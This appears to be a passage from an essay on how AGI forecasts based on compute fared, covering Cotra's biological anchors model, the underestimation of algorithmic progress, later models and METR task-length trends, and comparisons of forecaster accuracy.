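4. **Willingness to spend.** According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years until 2040 and growing more slowly after that, up to a limit of 1% of a large country's output.

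Multiplying the last three inputs gives the growth of effective compute, and the forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement. Cotra's median date was around 2050.

According to Astral Codex Ten, AGI in the model requires about 12 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. In a simplified version where effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. A requirement ten times higher delays the date by 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

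Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from methods. With Epoch AI's later figures, the growth was 10.7-fold, of which methods supplied threefold and physical compute 3.6-fold. The table keeps the physical growth of 3.6-fold in the last three rows and varies the contribution of methods across the published estimates:

| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date, starting from GPT-3 | Delay if AGI needs 10 times more |
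|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (2020 assumption) | 3.6-fold | 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.4-fold | 2037 | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 2032 | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 36-fold | 2028 | 8 months |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's because growth slows in later years in her model. While growth is fast, a tenfold error in the estimated computing requirement has little effect on the date. Across the last three rows alone, varying the assumed pace of algorithmic progress moves the date by nine years.

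Cotra's 2020 forecast, the most famous hardware-based forecast of AGI, missed mainly because it underestimated progress in software. On a log scale, methods account for about 77% of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, and physical compute for 23%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her estimates of budgets and chip prices were reasonably close, but she left out the growing length of training runs.

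People disagree about whether correcting that input fixes the method. Astral Codex Ten reports that a later version of the model gave 2030 when John Crox used Epoch AI's numbers, and argues that the strangest anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only if each guess has some connection to the truth. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the evolutionary anchor, and nobody has explained why their nervous systems should affect estimates of how much training an AI needs. The same post adds that reasoning models changed what a given amount of training compute could achieve, which the forecasting model did not account for.

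The retrospective understates the second criticism. Many people in the field now expect AGI around the corrected date of 2030, but that does not confirm the date, because nobody has yet built AGI and measured how much computing power it took. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs* claimed that replacing only Cotra's distribution for the requirement with a more reasonable one would have given a median of about 2030. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that means lowering the requirement by many factors of ten. One tenfold error is harmless, but reasonable people can differ about the requirement by far more than that.

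### What the later models changed

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's compute requirement and added feedback from AI to research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The size of this effect depends on how well AI labour can replace research compute, which is still unresolved. Davidson's growth inputs were also close to Cotra's, so his model underestimated algorithmic progress too. Correcting that underestimate made a larger difference than adding the feedback did.

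The AI Futures Project, which produced the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has moved further from the original biological anchors forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* credits the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, with dropping the anchors and using his own estimates of the compute AGI needs. The group also uses METR's measurements of the length of task an AI can complete. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guesses that AI will begin seriously improving itself once it can handle tasks that take a person a few weeks to a few months.

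This target is much easier to check than a comparison with the brain. METR's figure had reached 16 hours by May 2026. Three working weeks of 40 hours would be about three doublings away, and three working months about five. If each doubling took four months, the target would be between one and two years off. The difficulty now is interpreting the measurement. Astral Codex Ten warns that the threshold for real research could correspond to a quite different number on METR's chart. Compute still matters in such a forecast because it supports the trend in task length and is used to run experiments, but the forecaster no longer has to guess how many FLOP intelligence requires.

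### Whether forecasts from compute did better

Shorter-term AI predictions can already be checked against results, unlike forecasts of AGI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When an executive predicted something within six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

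Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months later. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which seems on track.

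*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, although many readers thought it extreme. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It has the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate that month was around $65 billion.

Todd's selection may make forecasters look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on two other benchmarks. Their only large miss was on a hacking test, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. They were looking one year ahead and could follow a visible trend. They did much worse on longer forecasts and on achievements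 with no trend to follow.

Compute-based forecasts and expert judgement are most fairly compared on spending, because both made predictions about it. In 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament gave a median of $100 million for the most expensive training run of 2030, and the 95th percentile of their forecasts was $250 million. Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5's final run imply a cost of between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Cotra's forecast may have been somewhat high, but the tournament's median for 2030 was already too low in 2025.

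Her method did better here because it made her multiply several growth rates and consider the incentive to build larger models, while people who estimate by instinct tend to expect quantities to rise by similar amounts each year. Todd reports a related error in his own early forecasts. He had treated going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark more like going from 10% to 12%, but near the bottom of an S-shaped curve it is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can also count compute before it comes online, because a data centre that will open in 2028 needs land, permits and a power connection now.

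Compute-based forecasts have had no clear advantage in predicting AGI. Cotra's original date of around 2050 was close to the 2047 date that Grace and colleagues reported for machines doing every task better than people. By 2022, Cotra had moved her date to 2040. Her model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now common, partly because it used single values rather than ranges for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress. A forecaster in 2024 also could not have predicted from information about data centres that models would solve famous problems in mathematics before they could reliably do office work.
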